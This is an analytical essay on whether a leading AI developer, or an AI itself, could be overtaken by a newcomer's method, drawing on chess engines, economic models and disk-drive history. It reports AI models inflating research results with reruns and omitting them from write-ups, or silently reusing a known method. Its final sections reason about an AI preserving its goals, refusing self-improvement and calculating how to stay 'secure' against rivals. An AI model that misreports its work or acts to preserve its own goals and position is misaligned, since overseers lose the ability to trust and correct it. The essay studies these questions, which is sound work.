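In chess, volunteers rebuilt AlphaZero as Leela Chess Zero. Gary Linscott, who started the project in early 2018, had been a Stockfish developer. People around the world lent their graphics chips to generate practice games. In May 2019 Leela beat Stockfish in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship by 53.5 points to 46.5, with 14 wins, 7 losses and 79 draws. Stockfish won the title back, lost it to Leela again in the spring of 2020 and regained it that summer, still using its handwritten method of scoring positions.

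In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network. The design came from computer shogi, where Yu Nasu had introduced it in 2018. A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can reuse most of the calculation from the previous position. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor inside a search of millions of positions a second. In the developers' tests, Stockfish 12, which included the network, played each opening against Stockfish 11 twice, once with each colour, and won at least ten times as many of these pairs of games as it lost.

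Stockfish adopted one part of AlphaZero's approach, the learned evaluation of positions, but kept its own alpha-beta search. AlphaZero's advantage over that kind of search had apparently come mostly from better evaluation, and combining good evaluation with a fast search proved stronger still. Stockfish also benefited from its past work, because its developers trained the early networks on positions that the old program had scored. They trained later networks on billions of positions from the Leela project, and in 2023 they removed the handwritten scoring altogether. Stockfish has won most of the major computer tournaments since 2020 and was still at the top of the main rating lists in 2025.

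Stockfish therefore lost its lead very quickly and regained it by adopting the newcomer's idea. This recovery was unusually easy because DeepMind had published its method and was not trying to hold the title, the Leela volunteers gave away their data, and Stockfish had no sales to protect. Established companies often have commercial reasons to switch slowly. Even so, Stockfish took nearly three years after DeepMind's first paper to add a neural network. If a leader could use its advantage to do something irreversible, a recovery after three years might come too late.

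### Innovations that pay off at scale

The transformer is the closest parallel to AlphaZero in the history of language models. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017, and it displaced the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given performance about sevenfold. On a logarithmic scale, that was a fifth of the total algorithmic gain over nine years, so if the estimate is right, most of the gain came from many other improvements.

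Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They first tried to reproduce the estimated 22,000-fold fall in the compute needed between 2012 and 2023. They replaced the newer components of a small modern transformer one at a time with older versions and measured how much more compute each version needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference, and all of them together, including the switch from the LSTM, gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

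They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives an advantage of about 350-fold. A second innovation, a better division of compute between model size and training data, adds a factor of 3.7. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models, but in 2022 DeepMind found that they should increase model size and training data equally. The earlier advice was wrong partly because it came from experiments with small models, and following it became less efficient as scale increased.

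Together these two changes account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, again on a logarithmic scale. Everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6.

On this account, large developers have gained far more from algorithms than small ones. The reconstructed gain is more than 3,000-fold for someone training at the 2023 frontier, but may be only 20-fold for someone using 10^16 operations, a tiny run by modern standards. That 20-fold gain is smaller than the improvement in hardware over a similar period. Large developers are also better placed to discover such methods. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation may look unimpressive in small experiments, and some could even make small models worse while improving large ones, as in the table of error rates above.

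The result also makes it harder to judge how fast a leader's methods are improving. *Mixture of experts* is a design in which only part of a large network runs at a time, and Gundlach and colleagues assume it makes a transformer twice as efficient at any scale. Suppose a company uses it for a series of ever larger models. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. The company may appear to keep finding better methods when it is only spending more on compute for the same two, the transformer and mixture of experts. A rival that learned both methods and bought the same compute would catch up at once.

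These numbers depend on a long extrapolation. In a newsletter article on software progress published by Epoch AI, the author notes that the experiments stopped at around 10^18 operations or less, so projecting them to 10^23 assumes the trend holds across five more powers of ten. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that small errors in the LSTM's slope could change the totals substantially. The article's author thinks better training data also explains much of the progress. Models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by innovations that help only at scale.

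An advantage for large developers also does not always protect the incumbent's lead. Google invented the transformer and had far more computing power than OpenAI, but it lost the lead because it was slower to commit that computing power to training very large language models with the transformer. OpenAI was ahead by the time ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

### A small group with a brain-like method

If the next important method works only at great expense, a small group has little chance of overtaking the leading companies. By contrast, Steven Byrnes, who studies how the human brain might inform AI, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that a small team could go from obscurity to superintelligence before anyone else had time to react.

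People have invented farming, science and computers using essentially one brain design, and the instructions for building that brain fit in a fairly small genome. In Byrnes's view, the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts with almost no knowledge. These points suggest a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers have not yet found. Byrnes thinks today's language models lack this core and get most of their power from imitating human text.

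Byrnes claims that once a system built on this core does anything impressive, turning it into a superintelligence will take very little further work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. To make a language model run a restaurant, a company might collect thousands of emails from restaurant owners or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in, whereas a person would learn on the job. An AI that also learned on the job would not need its developers to do separate research for each new skill. Byrnes also guesses that it could learn everything on something like a single gaming graphics card. If so, the incumbents' data centres would give them no advantage in building the first such system, although they could run many more copies once they had it.

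One objection is that if such a powerful method existed, someone would have found it already. Byrnes concedes that such discoveries are rare, but gives examples of valuable ideas that came much later than they could have, such as putting wheels on suitcases.

Readers of the essay raised a more serious objection, that someone will probably have a weaker but already useful version before anyone has the full method. That version would attract money and competitors, and companies could combine it with language models, so progress would look gradual from outside. One reader, in a detailed reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, was not convinced by Byrnes's case that this middle stage would be missing. Brains came in many intermediate versions, and so did the game programs that led to AlphaZero.

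Another commenter pointed to architectures such as RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, which differ from the transformer but roughly match its performance. If several designs reach the same level, the design may matter less than the amount of compute and data. This is decent evidence against an easy replacement for the transformer, but much weaker evidence against Byrnes, because developers train all these networks in broadly the same way, to predict text, and Byrnes expects a different approach. Someone replied in the same discussion that these networks may share a limit that comes from the whole approach.

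The guess of 0 to 30 person-years also favours incumbents. If 30 person-years of work remain, a team of five needs six years. A company that learned the basic method and assigned 300 capable researchers might need a few months, even allowing for the difficulty of dividing the work. If only one person-year remains, the team of five could finish in about ten weeks, before a company had organised a response. A small group therefore has a good chance only if it keeps the method secret or if almost no work is left when others find out.

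Scott Alexander makes a related argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), an essay aimed at people who think dangerous AI is far away because it would need a new approach. Alexander uses *Lindy's Law*, a rule of thumb that something should last about as long again as it already has. The transformer has dominated for nine years, so by this rule the next innovation of that size should take about nine more. In a common mathematical version of the rule, the chance of a change within x years is x/(T + x), where T is the number of years since the last one. This gives a 25% chance of another change as large as the transformer within three years, and a 25% chance of one as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, within about five.

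These dates are only as reliable as the rule, which ignores everything except the time since the last big change. The essay's account of how companies would respond matters more for a contest between developers. Alexander notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the data centres, so any leading laboratory willing to bet on a new method could quickly train it on a huge scale. If language models stop improving, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try the proposals they already have, after which progress will continue from where it left off.

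If this is right, a new approach would mostly change what the leading companies build, and they would stay ahead. But Alexander also says that laboratories won't risk pursuing new approaches while the old one still works. A newcomer could therefore overtake them if its method succeeds earlier than expected. Stockfish was still improving every year when AlphaZero passed it, so its developers had seen no slowdown that would suggest they needed a new idea.

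Much of this disagreement is about compute. One commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030. A small group could therefore afford to train a system that learns as efficiently as a person, but nobody yet knows how to build one. Every method that has taken the lead in language models so far has needed far more computing than a small group could buy.

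### Whether an incumbent's AI can find the next method

So far, AI has contributed most to improving methods that people have already found, which gives an incumbent less reason to expect that its own AI will invent the next method first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between paradigm shifts, with people making only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction.

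The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, shows a similar division. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, contributors credited AI systems with helping on four recent improvements. But people came up with some of the deeper ideas, including Muon, a new way of adjusting a network during training. Muon cut the record time by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9.

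In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an Epoch AI experiment that directly tested whether two AI models could invent a technique for improving a language model after its main training. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

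OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, apparently by adapting methods it already knew. The figure rises to 35% if one ignores how much its technique slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments, which made a good score more likely by chance. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results, but GPT-5.6 Sol left the reruns out of its write-up and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

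Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. GPT-6 Astra did best of all the models by rebuilding part of the method without saying so, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Neither did as well as the original method, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper.

An incumbent that had relied on these models to find new methods would have missed SDPO, and might have received a report claiming success. Stockfish recovered by absorbing a published idea, but the tests with the paper suggest that the models could not fully do that by themselves in this case. The company would have needed people to check the claims and finish the work.

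This result covers one technique and one small budget, and it may soon be out of date. Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. But a second group's report on two case studies, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, reached a similar conclusion. It observes that AI agents now make progress on research tasks whose answers are easy to check, but that much of AI research does not consist of such tasks.

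AI gives the incumbent some protection if it improves existing methods more easily than it invents new ones. In the first example above, the new method starts six doublings behind, gains three a year while the old method gains one, and catches up in three years. If AI doubles the old method's pace, catching up takes six years, and if AI triples it, the new method never catches up. But the newcomer can use AI too, perhaps by renting the incumbent's models. If AI doubles both rates, the new method catches up in a year and a half.

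The incumbent can also adopt new methods developed elsewhere. Keller Jordan, who led the work on the Muon optimizer, developed it in public on a small model and later joined OpenAI. The Chinese company Moonshot AI then used a modified version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

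## How past technological leaders were overtaken

An incumbent that adopts every good idea as soon as it appears should be very hard to overtake. But leading nations and companies have often kept an old method long after a better one was available, and some never switched. Economists have several explanations for this, and in most of them the leader behaves sensibly.

### Nations that stayed with what they knew

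In *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993) ask why economic leadership moves between countries when success usually helps a country succeed further. They cite estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, in which the Dutch produced about 50% more per person than the British in 1700. By 1820 the British were about 14% ahead of the Dutch, and by 1950 the Americans were more than 50% ahead of the British.

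One model of leapfrogging has two countries, Britain and the United States, which are equally good at growing food. Britain starts out better at manufacturing. Countries improve at manufacturing by doing it, and the know-how stays within each country because people mostly pass it on in person. Britain makes all the manufactured goods, so it gets all the practice and its lead grows. But practice with any one technology brings diminishing returns, and occasionally a new technology appears that neither country has experience with.

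Suppose a British worker makes 10 units a day with the old technology and a beginner makes 8 with the new one. No British firm gains by switching. American wages, however, are two-thirds of British wages. In the model this gap comes from demand. If people spend 60% of their income on manufactured goods and 40% on food, wages in the manufacturing country are 1.5 times as high. For the price of one British worker, an American firm can hire one and a half, who make 12 units a day with the new technology. American firms therefore adopt it even though it is at first less productive than the old one. At these wages, switching is profitable if a beginner can make more than about 6.7 units. If the new technology eventually allows 15 units a day and the old one never gets beyond 11, the United States overtakes Britain.

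In the model, British firms keep the old technology even if their managers are far-sighted, because know-how is shared across the whole country. A firm that switched early would bear the cost of learning, and its competitors would share the benefit. Brezis and colleagues point out that even a firm that expected all the others to switch would do better to keep the old technology until it became the more expensive one. Every firm reasons this way, so none switches early. A well-informed government could change this by paying firms to switch.

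Overtaking of this kind requires four conditions:

- the gap in wages between the leader and its challengers is large
- the new technology looks unproductive at first to experienced producers
- experience with the old technology is not much help with the new one
- the new technology eventually becomes substantially better than the old

Brezis and colleagues apply this to the Dutch, who led in shipping, banking and trade in the 18th century and took little interest in cotton spinning. The English, who were somewhat poorer, developed it instead. As late as 1776, Adam Smith described Holland as richer than England for its size, with higher wages.

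The historical cases illustrate the model but do not test it. Britain had plentiful coal and the United States had a far larger home market, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of wages. Brezis and colleagues also suggested in 1993 that Japan might be overtaking the United States, but Japan's growth slowed sharply in the following years and it never overtook the United States. The Dutch were about 10% ahead of the British again by 1979, on Maddison's figures, so the loss of a lead is not always permanent.

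### When expertise makes switching a step down

*Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) showed that a leader can get stuck with its current technology even when it keeps all the benefits of its own learning. In the paper's model, a user becomes more productive by learning how best to set up a technology. Every technology has a limit, so long-run growth requires moving repeatedly to better ones. But the user loses some expertise with each move, and loses more when the leap is bigger.

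A simplified version with two technologies shows how this lets a beginner overtake an expert. Let

output = G × (1 − u − 0.1)

where G is the technology's potential, u is the user's uncertainty about the best settings, and 0.1 is a loss from random variation that no amount of practice removes. G is 1 for the old technology and 1.2 for the new one. A user who switches keeps half of the old uncertainty and adds 0.2, since the new technology has settings of its own. Each round of practice then reduces u to 0.1u/(0.1 + u). The expert starts with no uncertainty and the beginner with 0.4.

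| | Expert | Beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Old technology, first round | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Old technology, second round | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| New technology, first round | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| New technology, second round | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| New technology, after long practice | 1.08 | 1.08 |

In the first round, switching would lower the expert's output by 7% but raise the beginner's by 20%. If both look only one round ahead, only the beginner switches. By the second round the beginner is ahead, 0.98 to 0.90, and with long practice its advantage reaches 20%.

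The expert turns down only moderate improvements. If the new technology had 30% more potential instead of 20%, the expert would also switch immediately. If the leap were too large, neither user would switch. For example, if switching added 0.3 to the uncertainty, the beginner's output would drop from 0.50 to 0.48.

This kind of lock-in depends heavily on impatience. An expert that plans just two rounds ahead produces 1.84 in total by switching and 1.80 by staying, so it switches. Since the loss is temporary and the gain is permanent, a patient enough expert always switches in this example. An AI incumbent that plans years ahead would be unlikely to get locked in this way.

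A lot of expertise can be at stake. In *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves*, Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995) compare a Bayesian model with records of real learning. They note that practice has had huge effects on productivity in some activities, though growth within any one process probably has a limit.

### What a monopolist has to lose

Even an incumbent that could switch to a new technology at no cost may not want to. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist gains less from an innovation than an outsider would, because the new product takes sales from the old one. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) calls this by its usual name, the replacement effect.

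Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year from its product and would earn $150 million from a better one. It gains only $50 million a year by innovating, while an outsider that took over the market with the better product would gain the full $150 million. If development costs the equivalent of $80 million a year, only the outsider develops the better product.

Arrow considered a monopolist that faced no threat of entry. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered one whose rival would bring out the better product unless the monopolist did so first. Suppose the improvement is modest enough for both companies to stay in business, and competition then lowers prices until the monopolist earns $40 million a year and the rival $70 million. If the monopolist innovates first, it earns $150 million instead of $40 million. Innovating first is therefore worth $110 million a year to the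 monopolist and only $70 million to the rival, so the monopolist should be willing to spend more on it. This is because two competitors together earn less than one monopolist.

That advantage disappears if the new product is what economists call a *drastic* innovation, one so good that the loser earns nothing. Winning is then worth $150 million to either company.

Gilbert and Newbery also assumed that the company willing to spend the most was certain to win. Jennifer Reinganum dropped that assumption in 1983 and got the opposite result for drastic innovations. If everyone knows when a rival will succeed, the monopolist will lose its old profits then whatever it does. If the date is uncertain, the monopolist keeps those profits until some company succeeds, so its own research ends them sooner.

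Suppose a monopolist and a rival are racing to develop a drastic innovation, one that would make the monopolist's current product obsolete, and that winning is worth $1.5 billion. If neither succeeds today, each still has a chance of winning later that is worth $400 million, and the monopolist can also expect another $300 million from its old product. Immediate success would improve the rival's position by $1.1 billion but the monopolist's by $800 million, because the monopolist would be replacing profits it already earns (the replacement effect). The rival therefore spends more on research and is more likely to win. For smaller improvements, the monopolist's fear of entry can still outweigh the replacement effect.

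An incumbent can also stay ahead by buying a patent from the company that beat it to the invention. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the original paper's result depends on inventors being unable to sell their patents. If they can sell, the most efficient researcher wins the race, and the monopolist doesn't need to outspend a better inventor.

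More recent models also allow for learning. In *Strategic experimentation and disruptive technological change*, Schivardi and Schneider (2008) modelled an incumbent and a startup that both work on an old and a new technology while finding out which has more potential. *Disruptive Timing* lets the newcomer choose when to enter, and a well-timed entry can delay or prevent the incumbent's switch. Whether a leader will innovate first depends on the size of the improvement, the threat of entry and how predictable success is, so theory alone does not settle the question.

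### Hard disk drives

The disk drive industry is the standard example of newcomers displacing leaders. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, it moved from 14-inch disks to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5 inches. Only about half of the established companies ever adopted the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

*The Innovator's Dilemma* (Christensen, 1997) argues that established disk-drive makers lost their lead because they focused on their best customers. Each smaller drive stored less at first, so these customers, the makers of large computers, did not want it. Newcomers sold it to makers of a new, smaller kind of computer and improved it until it was good enough for the older market too. By then they had more experience with it than anyone else.

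*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) used the same industry to measure how much of the delay came from the replacement effect. An earlier draft (Igami, 2013) explains the method in detail. The data came from annual trade reports that listed the world's drive manufacturers, including those that had announced a drive but not yet shipped one. Igami focused on the shift from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998 because both sizes went into desktop computers and competed directly.

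Igami estimated how readily buyers would replace one size with the other, and used this to calculate each company's profits under different numbers of competitors. He then estimated the innovation costs that best explained which companies adopted the new drive, entered the industry or left it. He reran the model with one motive or advantage removed at a time. The results below, from the draft, show how far incumbents trailed newcomers in the percentage that had adopted the new drive, averaged over the first half of the period.

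| Version of the model | Incumbents' lag, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Everything included | 10.3 |
| No concern for sales of the old drive | 5.3 |
| No attempt to pre-empt rivals | 16.5 |
| No cost advantage for incumbents | 51.7 |

To remove incumbents' concern about losing old sales, Igami modeled each incumbent as two independent businesses, one selling old drives and the other free to develop new ones. That roughly halved the lag. In the published paper, Igami attributes at least 57% of the gap to the replacement effect. The three effects do not add up to 100% because two of them sped incumbents up. Gilbert and Newbery were right that incumbents would try to pre-empt rivals, but the replacement effect was stronger in this industry.

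Incumbents that delayed could also end up never adopting the new drive. The estimated chance that an incumbent would adopt it in a given year reached 37% as demand took off in 1988, then fell to 1%. By then, about a dozen companies were already making the new drive, which left too little profit for another.

Two features of the model limit what we can conclude from it. First, Igami estimated that innovation cost an incumbent 1.99 and a newcomer 4.60, but the newcomer could recover 4.00 of that by leaving the industry. The remaining 0.60 is less than the incumbent's cost, so newcomers may have been better at innovation itself. Second, the model assumes that every company correctly foresaw demand and production costs, so it cannot be used to test whether managers misjudged the new drives, which is a large part of Christensen's explanation.

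Established companies that switched fared rather well. At their peaks, seven incumbents were making both sizes and ten newcomers were making only the new one. In 1998, four of these incumbents and three newcomers were left. Being first did not guarantee success. The Scottish company Rodime was the first to make 3.5-inch drives in volume, in 1983, but was close to bankruptcy by 1989.

A leading firm kept its position when disk drives next shrank, from 3.5 to 2.5 inches. PrairieTek, a newcomer, introduced the 2.5-inch drive in 1989 and briefly had almost the whole market. Conner Peripherals, a leading maker of 3.5-inch drives, released its own version the following year and quickly took about 95% of sales. Conner already supplied the makers of portable computers, who wanted smaller drives, so its experience in making and selling drives helped it instead of holding it back.

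Scale then protected the largest hard drive makers for decades. Igami and Uetake (2016) studied how the industry shrank from about a dozen global manufacturers to three in twenty years. Seagate, one of the three, had been slow to adopt the 3.5-inch drive, and it bought Conner in 1996, much as Salant's argument would predict. Neither scale nor acquisitions protected drive makers from flash memory, a different technology that has since replaced disks in most laptops.

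### Chip-making equipment

The makers of photolithographic aligners also lost their lead, even though they tried to follow the new technology. These machines position a circuit pattern over a silicon wafer so that light can print it. For a study published in 1990, Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark collected data on the industry's products from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed people who had worked on them.

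*The Other Disruption* (2017) describes Henderson's findings. Aligners improved steadily, but the way manufacturers put them together also changed in four waves, and each wave produced a new leader. Perkin-Elmer, for example, made 78% of sales in one type of aligner but only about 10% in the next, where GCA made more than half. Prices stayed stable, so newcomers were not winning with a cheap, inferior product as they had in disk drives.

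Henderson and Clark called these changes *architectural innovations*. Most of the parts stayed much the same, but they affected one another in new ways. A company usually organizes its engineers into teams by the parts of its current product, and the teams learn which interactions they can safely ignore. When the design changes, some of that knowledge becomes wrong, and no team is responsible for noticing.

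Kasper Instruments made aligners that pressed the circuit pattern against the wafer. The next type held the pattern slightly above the wafer and had to control the gap very precisely. Kasper's engineers examined Canon's successful version and concluded that it was a copy of their own machine. They had missed the changes that made it work. Established companies across the industry spent money on the new designs, but their research was significantly less productive than the newcomers'.

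In Igami's account, incumbent disk drive makers were able to switch to the new technology but had too little to gain from it, a problem that better incentives would have solved. Incentives would not have solved the problem for incumbent makers of photolithographic aligners, because they wanted to switch but did it badly.

### How typical are these stories?

Some cases of leaders being overtaken are famous because they are dramatic. Few people write about a leader that adopted a new technology and stayed ahead.

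In 1993, Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis searched old publications to identify the market pioneers, the first companies to sell a new kind of product, in 50 product categories. They found that 47% of the pioneers had failed. The companies that led while each market was still young had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, and only 8% of them failed. Earlier surveys had found that pioneers did very well, but those surveys covered only businesses that still existed and often let companies describe themselves as pioneers.

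Ampex, one of the failed pioneers, introduced the first commercially successful video recorder in 1956 for about $50,000. Japanese companies spent roughly two decades developing one that households could afford. The study is good evidence that being first gives little protection, but weaker evidence about overtaking an established leader, because many of the pioneers never had a large business to defend.

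Christensen's theory has done poorly in more systematic tests. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* notes that researchers had rarely tested it and that the original work was based mainly on disk drives. Entrepreneur & Innovation Exchange (2017) describes a test in which researchers interviewed 82 experts, mostly academics, about whether 77 well-known cases of disruption matched the theory's three premises and its conclusion. Only seven cases matched all four. Konno (2026), a review of research on the theory, still finds important issues unresolved.

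The low match rate shows that a single explanation covers few cases, even among those chosen as examples of it. It does not show that leaders usually survive, because incumbents in the other 70 cases may have lost for different reasons, such as high costs or a new product they could not make. None of these studies gives the share of all technological leaders who lose their position when a better method appears, which would be the most useful figure here.

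### Would an AI incumbent be locked in?

In most of these cases, something kept the leader from making good use of the new technology in time. The history is a guide to AI only to the extent that something similar would hold back an AI incumbent, and some of these mechanisms apply to AI much better than others.

The mechanism in Brezis and colleagues' model applies poorly to AI. In the model, a British firm would not pay to learn the new technology because its competitors would share the benefit, but an AI developer can keep most of what it learns secret, at least for a while. Much of the developer's experience also remains useful, because data, chips, software and tests of new models are valuable under most methods proposed so far. The high wages in the model do have a rough equivalent in the value of an incumbent's computing power. If an hour on a chip earns the incumbent $4 from customers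 and a newcomer can rent the same hour for $2, an experiment costs the incumbent twice as much. This matters only when chips are so scarce that the incumbent cannot also rent more at $2.

Jovanovic and Nyarko's expert has to give up the old technology to practise with the new one, but an AI developer can keep using its current model while training a different kind. A trial using 5% of the developer's computing power takes up roughly 5% of its capacity and puts none of its expertise at risk. An AI doing its own research could do the same by assigning some of its copies to the new method.

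The replacement effect is weak while several developers are closely matched. If a rival's model will take most of an old model's sales within six months, the incumbent gives up at most six months of profit by replacing it first. AI companies regularly replace their own best-selling models for this reason. The effect would become stronger if one developer got so far ahead that it no longer feared new competitors. That developer would have less commercial reason to look for the next method, which would give a newcomer an opening. Stockfish's volunteers had no sales to protect, so the effect did not apply to them.

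Henderson and Clark's mechanism is the hardest to rule out because it does not depend on the incumbent's incentives. Engineers who have spent years improving transformers might test a new design with the settings and measurements that suit transformers, and reject it. Automated researchers trained on the same literature could repeat the mistake thousands of times in parallel. GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent reliance on familiar techniques in Epoch AI's experiment fits this pattern, though that is only one test. But an AI research team could try many more seemingly unpromising ideas than Kasper's engineers could, and it would not need to reorganise departments to act on the results.

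The pace of progress also matters. The Dutch had generations to respond to Britain, and disk-drive makers that switched technologies two years late often survived. Algorithms now improve so quickly that the same delay would harm an AI developer far more, and an incumbent that is only slightly locked in could fall far behind before it switched.

An AI that replaces itself with a better design may get a successor that doesn't share its goals. This could make it reluctant to switch even when it is patient, well informed and has no profits to protect. The leaders in these studies did not face this risk, because a company that replaces its disk drives is still the same company with the same shareholders.

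## Whether an AI can switch to a better design and keep its goals

An AI can move to faster chips, run more copies of itself or use better software tools without changing the trained network that determines how it behaves. But to move to a new architecture, it would have to train a successor, because the old network's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, are generally useless in a different design. The AI's goals would then have to form again in the new network.

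A "goal" here is whatever a system reliably works towards, whether or not the system has feelings about it. Today, people decide whether to train the next model, and they care about their company's aims, not the old model's. The difficulty of keeping goals through a change of design matters most if an AI controls its own development, or if its developers rely on it so heavily that its advice determines whether they train a successor.

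### Why most goals favour their own preservation

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that goal-seeking systems of almost any design will tend to improve themselves, since a more capable system can do more for its goals. In a talk based on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro explained why they would also be careful about it. An AI judges a proposed change by its current goals. A better algorithm is very valuable because it serves those goals for the rest of the AI's existence, but a change that subtly alters the goals does harm for just as long. Omohundro's example is an AI that loves books and then, after a random fault or a malicious suggestion, wants to burn them. The altered AI would be content, but the original AI makes the decision, and it would consider the result terrible.

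Omohundro allowed three exceptions, two of them obscure. The third could arise between rivals. An AI might gain by adopting a goal of retaliating against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and showing opponents this goal to deter them.

The argument gives an AI a reason to avoid changing its goals, but the AI might still accept some chance of losing them if the new design is much better. It therefore needs to know how large that chance is.

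### Trusting a more capable successor

An AI cannot find out whether its successor will keep its goals by working out everything the successor will do, because it would then already be as capable as the successor. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called this the *Vingean principle*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), an AI has to reason about its successor in general terms. A chess beginner does this when predicting that a grandmaster will win without knowing which moves the grandmaster will make.

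In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this kind of trust using idealised agents that act only on mathematical proof. They wanted each agent to be able to approve a similar successor, which could then approve another, and so on. They ran into a difficulty when an agent and its successor used the same axioms.

By inspecting the child's program, the parent can prove that the child acts only after proving that the action is safe. To conclude that whatever the child does will be safe, the parent also needs the rule that anything these axioms prove safe really is safe. But by a theorem of the mathematician Martin Löb, a consistent system can prove such a rule about a statement only if it can already prove the statement itself. The parent would therefore have to prove each of the child's actions safe in advance, and then it would gain little from having a more capable child.

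The parent can trust a child that uses weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. That child can trust only a still weaker grandchild, and after enough generations the axioms can't be weakened any further. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this, but they have strange side effects. In one version, the agents trust their successors but also believe that a standard foundation of mathematics contains a contradiction.

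Real AI systems act on probabilities without waiting for proof, so Löb's theorem does not block them in the same way. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results on when agents that maximise expected value will keep their properties over time. These results help with the logical problem, but an AI would still need to examine a newly trained network to find out what goals the network will pursue.

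### Salib's argument

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) builds on that practical difficulty. People have reason to fear a more capable AI whose goals differ from theirs, and Salib, a law professor, points out that an AI has the same reason to fear its own improved successor.

Suppose an AI trained to make paper clips wants to build a better clip-maker. The obvious method is to train the successor with the same reward. If that reward counts only the clips each AI makes itself, the two will compete for steel. A shared reward would avoid this, but the first AI may never have learned to care about the reward. After earning it thousands of times by bending wire, it may have come to value bending. Its successor might find that casting clips is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The first AI would then consider the successor a failure, even though it made more clips.

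In *goal misgeneralisation*, an AI learns a goal that merely went along with the reward in training. In one experiment that Salib cites, an AI earned rewards for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. An AI that had learned its goals in this way couldn't simply copy them into a successor, because they would be spread across billions of weights and it would first have to work out what those weights meant.

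Whether an AI holds back depends on the order in which it becomes able to recognise this risk, improve itself and *align* a successor (give it matching goals). Salib expects the abilities to arrive in that order, because most people can follow the argument for the risk, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI of roughly human ability would then refuse to improve itself until it could do so safely. Salib predicts that progress would level off for a time, "at least if AIs have their way".

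Progress has not levelled off so far, but people direct the research, and Salib's prediction is about AIs that can choose whether to improve themselves. The evidence suggests that current models will help build their successors when asked, so AIs' reluctance to self-improve slows progress less in practice than in Salib's argument.

### When switching pays

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose an incumbent AI has a 0.6 chance of remaining secure if it keeps its present design, where "secure" means that it, or a successor with the same goals, survives and keeps its position. If it switches to a better design and its goals carry over, the chance is 0.95. If they don't carry over, it counts the result as a complete loss, however well the successor does. With q as the chance of carry-over, switching pays if

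0.95 × q > 0.6

so q must exceed about 0.63. The threshold falls as rivals become more threatening:

| Chance of remaining secure with the old design | Chance of carry-over needed to justify switching |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 |

An AI that put q at one half would keep its old design while rivals were weak and risk switching to the new one once they were strong. By then it could easily be too late. In the table, the new design protects the AI equally well against every rival. If strong rivals also cut the new design's 0.95 to 0.6, the threshold in the third row would rise from 0.32 to 0.5.

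The threshold is lower if the AI places some value on a successor with partly different goals. If it values such a successor at 0.3, it needs a carry-over chance of only 0.46 in the original example.

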